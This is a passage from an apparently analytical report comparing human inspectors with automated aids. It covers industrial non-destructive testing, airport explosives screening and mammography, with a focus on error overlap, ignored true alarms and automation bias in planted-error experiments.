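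*Comparative Analysis of Human Operators and Advanced Technologies in the Visual Inspection* compared three machines with 50 inspectors, engineers and assembly staff at an engine maintenance company. In each comparison, people and machines examined the same blades or images.

| Task | People's accuracy | Machine's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 118 photographs of separate blades | 76.2% | 48.8% (image-processing program) |
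| 20 images from inside an engine | 63.8% | 47.4% (commercial AI prototype) |
| 26 physical blades | 84.0% | 100% (3D scanner) |

The image-processing program flagged 42.2% of defective blades and 27.8% of sound ones, so its d′ was only 0.39. These figures imply that about 78% of the photographs showed a defect, which makes the accuracy figures for photographs misleading. Someone who rejected every blade without looking would have scored about as well as the staff. The 3D scanner's perfect score is more impressive, but the researchers did not test it on blades with deposits, a common cause of false alarms among people, and it can't be used inside an assembled engine.

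The image-processing program found every curled blade tip, while people missed 11% of them. It did badly on dents in the face of the blade because its designers had built it to detect damage along the edges. The AI prototype found none of the bent blades in the engine images. It marked harmless deposits as defects and missed real defects that looked much like them, but it raised only half as many false alarms as the staff.

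Even so, the staff and the image-processing program had difficulty with mostly the same types of defect. Both did worst on the two kinds of dent and did well on tears. The rank correlation between their detection rates across the seven defect types is about 0.7. That figure is rough because there are only seven types, but it suggests that faint defects are harder for both to detect, as in the example of clear and faint defects where φ was 0.31.

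The study also measured how often people and machines repeated their answers. All three machines gave the same verdict every time. The staff repeated their earlier verdict on 82.5% of repeated blades and changed it on the other 17.5%. If their errors had all been random lapses, equally likely on any blade, people with an accuracy of 76.2% would have changed their answers on 2 × 0.762 × 0.238, or 36%, of the blades. The staff changed theirs about half as often, which corresponds to a φ of about 0.5 between one person's errors on two occasions, compared with 1 for a machine.

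About half of people's errors in this task were therefore occasional lapses, and the other half were habitual. A person who inspected the blades twice would be wrong both times on about 15% of them, compared with 6% if her errors were independent. The estimate is rough because the two percentages come from overlapping sets of experiments and some people may have remembered a blade from the first time.

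### Whether people and classifiers fail on the same images

To calculate φ between an analyst and an algorithm, researchers need to know which items each got wrong, and none of these comparisons reports that. Psychologists and computer scientists have measured it with photographs of everyday objects. In 2020 Robert Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann proposed a measure called error consistency:

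κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The two agree when both are right or both are wrong, and the expected agreement is how often they would agree if their errors were independent. For the laboratory worker and assistant with hit rates of 80% and 60%, the expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 56%. If they actually agreed on 72% of hazards, κ would be (0.72 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or about 0.36. Like φ, κ is 0 when the errors are independent.

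Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann found that neural networks with quite different designs made very similar mistakes, but these overlapped with people's mistakes only slightly more than expected by chance. This suggests that a person and an algorithm may catch more of each other's mistakes than two algorithms would.

Later networks have become somewhat more like people. In *Partial Success in Closing the Gap Between Human and Machine Vision* (2021), Geirhos and colleagues tested 90 people and a range of newer models on distorted and otherwise unusual images. The best models were more accurate than people on most of the image sets, but they still made different errors. Their errors often overlapped more with people's when the models had much more training data. An algorithm could therefore become more accurate but less useful as a check on a person, because it would miss more of the same items.

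Photographs of bears and boats are a poor substitute for ultrasonic echoes, because people recognize everyday objects easily and the distortions in these experiments have no close equivalent in a weld. It would be simple to measure inspection mistakes directly with existing mock-ups, by having analysts and an algorithm read the same data separately and publishing their answers for each flaw.

### Causes of error, measured and asserted

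In the table, "measured" means that an experiment isolated or counted the error. "Inferred" means that researchers measured the failure but not its cause, and "asserted" means that they proposed a cause without testing it.

| Detector | Cause of error | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Never looking at the target | Measured | Eye tracking in a laboratory search task |
| People | Noticing a defect and accepting it | Measured | 14.1% of inspectors, for nicks and dents on steel cylinders |
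| People | Overruling a colleague's correct report | Measured | 13 of 33 cases, for three difficult tube cracks |
| People | Judging the same item differently on another day | Measured | 17.5% of repeated engine blades |
| People | Expecting a flaw's signal to look a certain way | Asserted | Steam-generator test |
| People | Fatigue | Asserted | Steam-generator test |
| Algorithms | A different probe or beam angle | Measured | Detection fell to zero in several tests |
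| Algorithms | A change in how the images are prepared | Measured | Detection fell from 83% to zero on one plate |
| Algorithms | A weld between the probe and the crack | Inferred | 31% of flawed images flagged in one test, none in another |
| Algorithms | Poor lighting, or deposits that resemble defects | Asserted | Examples from engine images, without counts |
| Both | A flaw that leaves almost no signal in the data | Inferred | One worn area that all 11 teams missed |

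## Experiments that compare inspectors with and without an automated aid

In the tests on known flaws, people and algorithms worked separately. An analyst who can see what the algorithm has flagged may search and judge differently, so researchers can't work out a pair's performance from the separate scores. They need to test the person alone, the algorithm alone, and the person with the algorithm's advice on the same items. Complementarity requires the pair to outperform both the person alone and the algorithm alone.

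### Explosives alarms on the screener's monitor

Some X-ray machines for cabin bags have software that looks for explosives and draws a red frame around anything suspicious. Airports can use the frames in two ways. In on-screen resolution, the screener examines the framed area and decides whether the bag needs a further search, in which a second officer swabs it for traces of explosives or opens it. With an automated decision, every flagged bag gets this search.

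A Swiss group that includes Adrian Schwaninger, who also worked on the 18-week airport study, tested on-screen resolution in three experiments with professional screeners and simulated checkpoints. The aid was also simulated, with hit and false alarm rates that the researchers chose in advance.

Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested 122 screeners. The images contained guns, knives, complete bombs and bare explosives. A complete bomb has wires, a detonator and a power source, which trained screeners recognize, but a bare explosive often looks like a harmless organic lump. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2021), the newsletter of a research center that Schwaninger chairs, describes the three versions of the aid:

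| Version | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of machines in service | 86% | 20% | 1.9 |
| Fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 1.9 |
| Typical machine, switched on for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 0.8 |

The first two versions are equally sensitive and differ only in criterion.

Screeners working with the aid found 79% to 88% of the complete bombs, only slightly more than they found without it. The two more sensitive versions of the aid helped them find many more bare explosives. But with the version that detected 86% of bare explosives, screeners cleared about half of the bags in which it had correctly framed one. They therefore found about 43% of bare explosives by accepting its alarms, and at most another 14% that it had missed. This was more than screeners found without the aid, but well below the 86% that the software detected on its own.

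Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, hid every bomb inside an electronic device, such as a notebook computer or a kettle. They randomly assigned 100 screeners to three groups and analyzed data from 98. One group saw the devices in trays without an automated aid, a second saw them in trays with the aid, and a third saw them in packed bags with the aid. The aid flagged 12 of the 16 bombs (75%) and had a false alarm rate of 9%.

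The aided group found more bombs in trays than the unaided group but raised nearly twice as many false alarms. The hit rate with the aid, calculated from the published responses to flagged and unflagged bombs, was about 54% for bombs in trays and about 39% for bombs in bags. No group searched the packed bags without the aid, so the experiment can't show whether the aid helped there. The software alone would have found 75% of the bombs in both arrangements.

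The third experiment had very different results. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, put bombs in ordinary cabin bags without building them into electronics. The aid again flagged 75% of the bombs, with a false alarm rate of 7%. Screeners using it found 90% to 93% of the bombs and raised no more false alarms than the aid did, so they clearly outperformed the aid alone. We don't know whether they also outperformed unaided screeners, because nobody worked without the aid, and trained screeners are good at finding ordinary bombs anyway. The researchers excluded six of the 112 screeners for incomplete data and another seven for unusually low detection, and this second exclusion makes the combined performance look somewhat better.

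| Experiment and target | Aid's hit rate | Share of alarms that were true | Screeners alone | Pair's hit rate | True alarms cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, complete bombs | 86%, 60% or 21% | 30%, 50% or 30% | Slightly below the pair | 79–88% | Fewer than for bare explosives |
| 2020, bare explosives | 86% | 30% | Well below the pair | About 43–57% | About half |
| 2022, bombs in devices, in trays | 75% | 26% | Below the pair | About 54% | 42% |
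| 2022, bombs in devices, in bags | 75% | 26% | Not tested | About 39% | 54% |
| 2025, ordinary bombs | 75% | 60% | Not tested | 90–93% | At most about 13% |

(The last figure is an upper limit. It assumes that every bomb the screeners missed was one the aid had flagged.)

Screeners and the software together did best on targets that screeners could recognize themselves. Screeners often rejected the software's answer on targets they could not recognize, where it could have helped them most.

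### Why screeners cleared true alarms

The researchers attribute the lost hits mainly to the cry-wolf effect. When most alarms turn out to be false, people start to discount all of them, including the true ones.

In the 2020 experiment, screeners reported a threat in about 30% of flagged bags when 30% of the alarms were true, and in 48% when half were true. CASRA presents this match as evidence that screeners adjust to how often an alarm is right. The percentages must cover true and false alarms together, since the screeners found most of the complete bombs. The match is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because a screener who never made a mistake would also report a threat in 30% of flagged bags when 30% of the alarms were true.

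The true alarms that screeners cleared are better evidence. Screeners cleared many of them, especially when using the version with the most false alarms. But false alarms can't fully explain this, because with the same aid, screeners accepted alarms on complete bombs more often than alarms on bare explosives. A screener who sees wires and a detonator inside the frame can confirm the alarm herself, but one who sees only an organic lump has to rely on the software, and she knows that its alarms are usually false.

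Comparing the 2022 and 2025 experiments doesn't separate the two causes either, because in 2025 the alarms were more often true and the bombs were also easier to see.

Huegli and colleagues argue that screeners accepted fewer true alarms for devices inside bags because those images were harder to judge. Their figures also allow a different reading:

| Share that screeners reported as a threat | Devices in trays | Devices in bags |
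|---|---|---|
| Flagged bombs | 58% | 46% |
| Flagged harmless images | 13% | 8% |
| Unflagged bombs | 40% | 18% |
| Unflagged harmless images | 9% | 3% |

Screeners seem to have been about as good at telling true alarms from false ones in the packed bags as in the trays, since d′ for the flagged images is about 1.3 in both. For the unflagged images, it is 1.1 in trays and 1.0 in bags. The main difference is that screeners reported fewer of the packed bags, harmless or not, which suggests a stricter criterion. These are rough calculations from group averages, and the difference for flagged harmless images was not statistically significant. If this interpretation is right, telling screeners to accept alarms more readily could recover many of the lost hits.

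The experiments also show little about how discounting develops. In the 2022 and 2025 studies, the researchers told screeners the aid's error rates at the start and gave feedback only during practice. General distrust of the software doesn't seem to explain the discounting, because in the 2022 study the screeners' answers to a trust questionnaire did not correlate significantly with how often they followed the aid.

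Alarms at a real checkpoint are much less likely to be true than alarms in any of these experiments. CASRA estimates that 1% to 2% of the images a screener sees contain explosives, nearly all of them simulated threats or test items. At that prevalence, 4% to 8% of alarms from the 86% version would be true, compared with 30% in the experiment. If screeners discount alarms according to how often the alarms are true, they will discount them more at a checkpoint than in the experiment.

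### Searching every flagged bag

All three studies recommend taking the decision about flagged bags away from the screener. The airport can automate that decision or instruct screeners to send every flagged bag for a further search. Screeners would still examine every image for guns, knives and bombs that the software missed.

CASRA advises giving such instructions whenever fewer than half of the alarms are true, which in practice is nearly always. If 1% of images contained explosives, an aid that flagged 80% of those images would need a false alarm rate of about 0.8% or lower for at least half of its alarms to be true.

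The 2022 data allow an estimate of the change's benefits and drawbacks, assuming that screeners judge unflagged images as they did in the experiment and that the further search never misses a bomb.

| | Bombs found | Harmless images sent for a search |
|---|---|---|
| Devices in trays, screener resolves alarms | 54% | 9% |
| Devices in trays, every flagged image searched | 85% | 17% |
| Devices in bags, screener resolves alarms | 39% | 3.5% |
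| Devices in bags, every flagged image searched | 80% | 12% |

This is the either rule, and here it would beat the software's 75%. In 10,000 packed bags, 10 of them containing bombs, it would find about four more bombs and add about 830 needless searches, or roughly 200 for each extra bomb. Bombs are far rarer than that in practice, so the number of needless searches for each extra bomb would be far higher.

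Checkpoint capacity is a tighter limit. CASRA cites simulations in which checkpoints could search 5% of bags without extra staff, and calls searching 20% impractical. The 12% and 17% in the table fall between these figures, partly because screeners also send some unflagged bags to be searched. The US National Academies warn in a report on baggage screening that resolving false alarms can take staff away from work that might detect other threats.

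An airport could also choose software with a stricter criterion and search every bag it flags. This could find more explosives despite the software's lower hit rate, because screeners could not overrule the alarms. In the 2020 experiment, screeners who could overrule software with an 86% hit rate found at most about 57% of bare explosives. The version with a 60% hit rate would find 60% if every flagged bag were searched, and it would flag only 5% of harmless bags. Newer machines based on computed tomography, which builds a three-dimensional image, may ease the trade-off between hits and false alarms. Huegli and colleagues expected these machines' false alarm rates to fall below 5%, based on information from airports and manufacturers rather than a test.

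None of the three experiments tested the arrangement recommended in their papers. *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues, 2018) did examine both on-screen resolution and automated decision, and concluded that airports should consider automated decision instead. But an officer still has to judge the bag at the second search, and because nearly every flagged bag will be harmless, she too may start to discount alarms. She does have new evidence from the swab or the open bag, whereas the first screener has only the image that the software has already analyzed.

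A less drastic option is to keep on-screen resolution but give screeners a fixed procedure for it. Hättenschwiler, Merks and Schwaninger (2018) conclude in *Airport security X-ray screening of hold baggage* that such a procedure could raise screeners' sensitivity with three-dimensional images. If it works, it would avoid many of the extra searches.

### Where the frame appears

An explosives alarm can also affect the search for other weapons. In the 2025 experiment, every group saw 32 incorrect alarms. In the first group, these all appeared in harmless bags. In the second, they all appeared in bags with a gun or knife elsewhere in the image, and the third group saw a mixture. The second and third groups found fewer knives than the first, a difference Huegli and colleagues describe as about 8 percentage points. The difference was smaller for guns, which are easier to see.

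The researchers suggest that people may stop searching after dealing with the frame, but they did not track eye movements, so this remains a guess. Although screeners recognized many of the misplaced alarms as wrong, they evidently didn't always find the knife. So even if an aid helps screeners detect explosives, its overall value also depends on how it affects their detection of other targets. Sending every flagged bag to a second officer would help only if that officer opens it, since a swab for explosives won't reveal a knife.

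### Two levels of alarm or four

Software can also report a confidence level, which in theory should help a person decide when to overrule it. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, tested this with 18 graduate students searching simulated subway baggage for guns, knives, scissors and cutters. Each student worked with an aid that was right on 70%, 80% or 90% of images. In one block of 100 images, the aid labeled each image "Danger" or "Safe." In another, it also used "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain cases.

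With two messages, the pairs had a higher d′ than the aid at every level of accuracy. Zhou did not test the students without the aid, but estimates that most of them would have had a d′ of about 2. If so, the formula for combining two detectors gives the highest d′ each pair could reach, assuming that the evidence is uncorrelated and the pair uses all of it.

| Aid's accuracy | Aid's d′ | Pair's d′, two messages | Theoretical limit |
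|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.05 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 80% | 1.68 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 90% | 2.56 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

When the aid was 70% accurate, the pair's d′ was 70% higher than the aid's but probably no higher than the students would have achieved alone. The estimates for 80% and 90% accuracy are consistent with the pair performing better than either the students or the aid alone, although the gain over the aid at 90% was small.

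With four messages, the pair's d′ at 90% accuracy was only 1.87, below the aid's 2.56 and perhaps below the students' own ability. Zhou suggests that the extra messages carry little information when the aid is nearly always right, and that they confuse people. The aid's design contradicts the first claim. At 90% accuracy, the two less confident messages, "Warning" and "Possible safe", covered about 16 of every 100 images and included 6 of the aid's 10 errors. A student could have accepted the confident messages and concentrated on those 16 images, but the students apparently did not use the extra information well.

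This result needs to be replicated before anyone designs a checkpoint around it. Only six students were tested at each level of accuracy, none of them trained screeners, and 30% of the images contained a target. Zhou also excluded a participant for being less accurate than the aid, on the grounds that he had misunderstood or ignored the instructions. He may have, but the experiment tested whether pairs beat the aid, so excluding someone who did worse than the aid favors the pairs.

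A third block used pre-screening, and the students with the 90% aid gave this arrangement their highest trust ratings. However, the d′ analysis excluded this block, so there is no evidence that the students performed better with pre-screening.

### Dividing the work on carbon-fibre parts

Inspectors of aircraft parts have more time than airport screeners and can look at the same data from several angles. In *Human-machine collaborative automation strategies for ultrasonic phased array data analysis*, Tunukovic, McKnight and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of using software to analyse ultrasonic data from two carbon-fibre reference parts. The parts contained 36 artificial defects, mostly small pieces of plastic embedded between the layers.

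The researchers used three algorithms, each on a different view of the data. An anomaly detector trained on defect-free material marked cross-sections that looked unusual. An object detector drew boxes on a top-down map of the part. A slower volume model analyzed the full three-dimensional scan.

They describe three divisions of labor:

- At level 1, the inspector reviews all the data with the software's suggestions and makes every decision.
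- At level 2, the anomaly detector and the object detector work separately. The system accepts a defect if both report it and sends disagreements to the inspector.
- At level 3, the volume model settles the disagreements and the inspector only supervises.

The study measured the algorithms' performance but did not measure any inspector's judgments at any level. The level 1 scores come from the algorithms working alone, and the perfect score at level 2 assumes that the inspector settles every disagreement correctly.

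| Arrangement | Defects missed, of 36 | False alarms | Human judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detector alone | 3 | 7 | None |
| Object detector alone | 0 | 4 | None |
| Volume model alone | 0 | 9 | None |
| Level 2 | 0 | 0 after review | Assumed correct on 14 disagreements |
| Level 3 | 0 | 0 | None |

Level 3 beat its best member, the object detector, but only by removing four false alarms, since the detector had already found every defect. Tunukovic and colleagues report that the F1 score, which combines the hit rate with the share of reports that are real, improved by up to 17.2%. That figure compares level 3 with the volume model on one part. Compared with the object detector, the gain was 4 points on one part and about 8 on the other.

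The false alarms disappeared because the algorithms raised them in different places. For example, the anomaly detector raised a false alarm at a change in the part's thickness, but the object detector did not. This is some evidence that algorithms that read different views can differ usefully in the errors they make. The experiment provides little evidence about misses, because only one of the three algorithms missed anything. Natural defects such as porosity, which have less regular shapes than plastic squares, would be a harder test. Even 36 hits out of 36 are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true hit rate as low as 92%.

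Speed is the clearer advantage. Level 3 took 94 seconds for one part and 57 seconds for the other. The researchers say an inspector typically needs about 40 minutes for a part roughly twice as large, and longer if it has defects, but they did not time an inspector on these parts.

Level 2 would save the inspector most of her reading, since she would examine 14 places instead of two whole parts. But only three of those places, or 21%, contained a real defect, which is slightly below the share of true alarms in the 2022 airport experiment. She might well judge all 14 correctly, because she would have more time than a screener and better views of the data. But if she dismissed half of the real defects, as screeners did, the system would miss one or two that the object detector had found by itself.

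## Experiments that give inspectors wrong advice

The airport screeners often rejected alarms that were correct. People also make the opposite mistake of following an aid that is wrong. Researchers measure how often this happens by planting errors in an aid's output and counting how many the user misses.

### Bias, complacency and reasonable reliance

Automation bias means giving an algorithm's output too much weight, and it leads to two kinds of error. An analyst makes an error of commission when she acts on wrong advice, for example by reporting a crack because the algorithm flagged the edge of a weld. She makes an error of omission when she misses a real crack because the algorithm did not flag it. Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, traces the term to the psychologists Mosier and Skitka, who in 1996 described people using automated cues as a shortcut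 instead of searching carefully for information.

Complacency is a failure to check. A pilot who never checks whether the autopilot is holding its course is complacent even on a flight where it works perfectly. Complacency therefore shows in what people look at, while automation bias shows in what they decide. In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey say complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. They also consider attention central to automation bias. An analyst who looks less carefully at regions the algorithm hasn't flagged will miss more of the cracks there.

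Later experiments by Manzey and colleagues, which Bertović describes, suggest that some people who follow wrong advice skip part of the check, while others look at contradictory evidence but discount it or don't take it in. Requiring analysts to open every image would help only those who skip part of the check.

It is also often sensible to follow an aid that is usually right, even though this means sometimes following it when it is wrong. Take the analyst from the earlier examples and the algorithm with a 90% hit rate, and assume again that their errors are independent. If she gave the flags their proper weight, she would need less evidence of her own to report a flagged region and more to report an unflagged one. On the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, her results would change like this:

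| | Analyst alone | Analyst who weights the flags correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate on defects that the algorithm flags | 80% | 96% |
| Hit rate on defects that the algorithm misses | 80% | 48% |
| Hit rate overall | 80% | 91% |
| False alarm rate overall | 5% | 2.7% |

She now catches far fewer of the algorithm's misses than she would alone, yet she is doing exactly what she should, and both of her overall rates have improved. A drop like this is therefore automation bias only if it is larger than the aid's record justifies. To judge that, researchers need to know how people perform on the same items without the aid, and how reliable those people had reason to think the aid was.

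### Trainees who checked a weld report

Of the experiments with planted errors, Bertović's own is the closest to real inspection. She ran it while at Germany's Federal Institute for Materials Research and Testing. Seventy trainees in non-destructive testing, none of whom had read recorded data before, had 30 minutes of instruction and then checked reports on eddy-current images of seven welds. The welds contained 36 defects that engineers had made deliberately. Bertović had prepared the reports and put seven errors in them, but the trainees believed that an automated aid had written them.

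| Planted error | Number in the reports | Average number that trainees accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Defect left out | 3 | 1.75 |
| Wrong size | 2 | 0.97 |
| False alarm | 2 | 1.07 |

Bertović describes this as almost half of the errors, but the averages add up to 3.8 out of 7, or 54%. All 68 trainees whose results she analyzed accepted at least one error.

Nobody examined the images without a report, because Bertović took automation bias as established by earlier research. The trainees might have overlooked some of the three missing defects even without the report. Her experiment shows that trainees checking a report miss about half of such errors, but not how many of those misses the report caused.

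The check still helped detection, raising the average number of defects reported from 33 to about 34 of the 36. But it made sizing worse. The number of wrong sizes rose from two to nearly five, mostly because the trainees changed sizes that had been right. Bertović suspects that they misapplied the measuring rule or mixed up their spreadsheets, so these errors are probably weak evidence about whether they distrusted the aid.

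Screen recordings of 44 trainees link the accepted errors to skipped checks. The trainees were told to zoom in on and measure every indication, but only 57% zoomed in on all of them and only 39% measured them all. Those who accepted the omission of two or three defects zoomed in much less often than those who accepted one or none, by about 1.6 standard deviations. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's account of attention but doesn't prove it, because zooming in on a listed defect can't reveal an unlisted one somewhere else, and the trainees who zoomed in most may have been more thorough generally.

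Experiments with a control group make it more likely that the reports caused some of the misses. Bertović cites a flight simulation by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in which non-pilots watched for system problems. They detected 97% of the problems without an aid, but 59% with an aid that sometimes failed to give a warning. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, 65% of participants followed it at least once, even though their instruments contradicted it.

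### Radiologists and the effect of experience

Breast cancer screening has a comparison that safety inspection lacks, between people working with and without a computer aid. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, used software that marks areas where a cancer may be present. As Bertović describes the study, experienced readers examined 60 mammograms, half of which showed a cancer. The software had marked 10 of the 30 cancers correctly, put its mark in the wrong place for 11, and left 9 unmarked. Readers who saw this output detected significantly fewer of the 20 wrongly marked or unmarked cancers than readers who worked without it.

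The aided and unaided readings came from two separate studies, so differences between the groups of readers may account for part of the gap. The software also did unusually badly on these images, marking only a third of the cancers correctly. Readers who relied on its marks as much as they would on a good aid's would have missed cancers for that reason alone.

The same group looked at data from an earlier British trial of such software. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *CARS report CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers*, a standard analysis found no net effect on detection, but a further analysis found that the software helped in some cases and did harm in others, depending on the reader's sensitivity and the difficulty of the case. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues refer to both outcomes in the title of their paper, *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*.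 An average effect of zero can therefore hide a lot of automation bias if the aid does about as much good in other cases.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested the effect of experience. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions for the first 10 mammograms were all correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

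| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

When the suggestions were right, experience made almost no difference. An airport or a utility that tested its staff only with an aid that was working well would not learn who could cope when it failed. The table compares mammograms that had right suggestions with others that had wrong ones, not the same mammograms with and without advice, so the suggestions may not account for the whole drop. The 26-point gap between the most and least experienced readers when the suggestions were wrong is harder to explain by differences between the mammograms.

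Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, reports that systematic reviews agree with this pattern and find experts less vulnerable than novices, but not immune. Some research on pilots suggests the opposite. Mosier and colleagues found in 1996 that more experienced pilots relied more on automated cues, and in 1998 that they were less likely to notice when the automation had failed to report a problem. One possible reason is that "experience" covers different things. A radiologist with years of unaided reading can check the software against her own judgment, while a pilot with years on an automated flight deck has mostly learned that the automation works. If so, analysts who first learned to read ultrasonic data unaided will resist wrong advice better than those who learn with the algorithm, though nobody has shown this for inspection.

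### How advice reduces what a second detector adds

Suppose there are 100 defects, and the algorithm flags 80 of them and misses 20. An analyst working alone finds 70 of the 80 that the algorithm flags and 10 of the 20 that it misses, or 80 in total. When she sees the algorithm's output first, she accepts all 80 correct flags but finds only 5 of the 20 missed defects.

| | Found among the 80 that the algorithm flags | Found among the 20 that it misses | Total |
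|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Analyst alone | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Separate readings, report if either reports | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Advice | 80 | 5 | 85 |

Advice has cut the gain over the algorithm from 10 defects to 5. The analyst's eyesight and the algorithm's code are unchanged, but her answers now depend partly on the algorithm's, so she tends to miss the same defects.

Automation bias makes the pair with advice worse than it could be, but in this example the pair still does better than either member alone. It finds only 5 more defects than the algorithm, though. If the analyst also dismissed more than 5 of the 80 correct flags, much as screeners dismissed correct alarms when most alarms were false, the pair would find fewer defects than the algorithm by itself. With separate readings and the either rule, none of those correct flags would be lost.

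The same thing happens when the advice comes from a person. Radiologists speak of "satisfaction of report" when a reader misses something because she relied on a colleague's earlier interpretation, and Sanquist and Harrison apply the term to the crack at Palisades that analysts misread for years. But people don't follow every predecessor. In another of Bertović's experiments, trainees checked a report that supposedly came from a human inspector. Telling some of them that he was very experienced did not make them accept more of his errors. His report was so poor that they could see for themselves how much the claim was worth. (It was even poorer than Bertović intended. She had planned nine errors, and found out afterward that there were 13.)

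### Planted errors are more frequent than real ones

In Bertović's experiment the aid was wrong about 18% of the indications, and she puts the error rate at 12% to about 35% in earlier studies of automation bias. In Alberdi's study, a third of all images showed cancers that the software had missed or mismarked. No railway or utility would buy software that is wrong this often. A critic could fairly say that these studies exaggerate the harm, because a real aid would give people far fewer chances to follow wrong advice.

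The usual reply is that people catch rarer errors less often, because they learn that an aid needs watching by seeing it fail. Bertović cites an experiment by Oakley, Mouloua and Hancock (2003) in which people detected fewer failures as the automation's reliability rose from 35% to 95%. In another, by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), the aid made a single error. Up to half of the people using it missed the error, compared with one person among those who did the task by hand. But Dzindolet and colleagues found that people over-relied on aids to a similar degree whether the aids were right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time.

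The experiments on rare targets are another reason to expect the reply to hold in inspection. If one item in 1,000 has a defect and the algorithm misses 2% of defects, an analyst checking for missed defects is looking for something that occurs in one item in 50,000. People do badly even when targets are much more common than that and they have no algorithm to rely on.

Both sides are right, but about different quantities. In the example above, the algorithm misses 20 defects in 100 and the analyst catches a quarter of them, so 15 get through. If a better algorithm missed only 2, and she trusted it so much that she caught neither, only 2 would get through. Inspection would be much safer overall, although each of the algorithm's misses would be certain to get past her. Planted-error experiments therefore overstate how many defects an inspection with a good aid will miss, and probably understate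 how likely the analyst is to overlook a given miss. Her contribution as a safeguard shrinks toward zero as the algorithm improves, so these experiments give a plant little reason to rely on her to catch the algorithm's rare failures.

Medical results allow a rough estimate of how much bad advice would outweigh the benefit of good advice. Stein cites a randomized study in which clinicians diagnosed written cases. Advice from an accurate AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, and advice from a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. At those rates, the advice would do more harm than good once the bad share passed a threshold somewhere between 20% and 28%. This estimate treats all errors as equally serious. If the bad advice is concentrated on one dangerous kind of flaw, a much smaller share could do more harm than good.

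Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, used a design that suits the problem better. They had people work repeatedly with automation that functioned correctly before it first failed, by giving either wrong advice or none. An inspection version would have to run for weeks, with analysts who did not know that a failure was coming. Bertović's first planted error appeared within the first two images, which she considers one of the main faults of her experiment.

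Stein examines the use of AI to review nuclear safety documents, such as the risk assessments a plant submits to its regulator. Stein argues that reviewers may come to treat the absence of an AI warning as evidence that nothing is wrong, may each assume that somebody else has checked, and may lose skill. These are forecasts, since few regulators use such tools yet, and Stein acknowledges that direct evidence is limited. The argument relies on evidence from aviation and medicine, where people usually decide in seconds or minutes, while a nuclear review can take months and pass through several offices. The extra time could make independent checks easier, or it could give people longer to get used to skipping them.

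### Remedies and their results

Warnings are the easiest remedy to apply and the least effective. Bertović told half of her trainees that the aid was almost always correct and the other half that it was not always correct, but the two groups' ratings of its performance did not differ significantly. This was not a strong test, because all the trainees encountered an error early on, but she cites other studies in which telling people that an aid can fail did little to reduce automation bias. In a simulator study that Stein describes, pilots shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, although they had said beforehand that they would not.

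A more promising idea is to have the analyst record her own judgment before she sees the advice. The advice can still mislead her when she gives her final answer. Stein reports that in clinical studies where people answered before and after consulting an aid, they switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases. The procedure is useful because her first answer is independent of the aid and stays on file. In the example with 100 defects, a team that kept every defect reported in her first reading would find 90 instead of 85. It would also keep the false alarms from that reading, and she would have to read all of the data, so the team would lose much of the time that the algorithm was supposed to save.

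Designers often suggest showing people the evidence behind the advice. *Human-in-the-Loop*, a paper about AI in non-destructive testing, recommends explainable systems, training and better division of tasks, based on psychology rather than a trial. In the randomized study of clinicians, biased advice lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But the clinicians saw each explanation next to a diagnosis. Showing an analyst only the evidence might work better, for example the change in an echo since the last inspection, without calling it a crack. She would then judge the echo herself, though highlighting it would still draw her attention away from other echoes.

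Making people answer for their decisions has had mixed results. Mosier and Skitka's group found that it reduced errors among students but made no difference among professional pilots. The researchers thought this might be because people who choose that job already feel accountable. Stein reports that a personal sense of responsibility reduced both kinds of error, while compliance with procedures alone gave less protection. Inspectors already sign their reports, so they probably resemble the pilots more than the students. Adding a second person who sees the same advice isn't a reliable fix either. In one experiment, teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems that the automation had not flagged.

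Of the remedies, letting people see the aid fail during training has the best support. In experiments by Bahner and colleagues, people who had seen failures in training later checked the aid's output more and spent longer looking for what was wrong. Bertović's results also support this remedy. Trainees who found their first planted error early accepted an average of 2.9 of the seven planted errors, while those who found it later accepted 4.1. That comparison overstates the benefit, because people who are good at spotting errors tend to find the first one sooner. More checking also doesn't always lead to more detection, because some people look at contrary evidence without taking it in.

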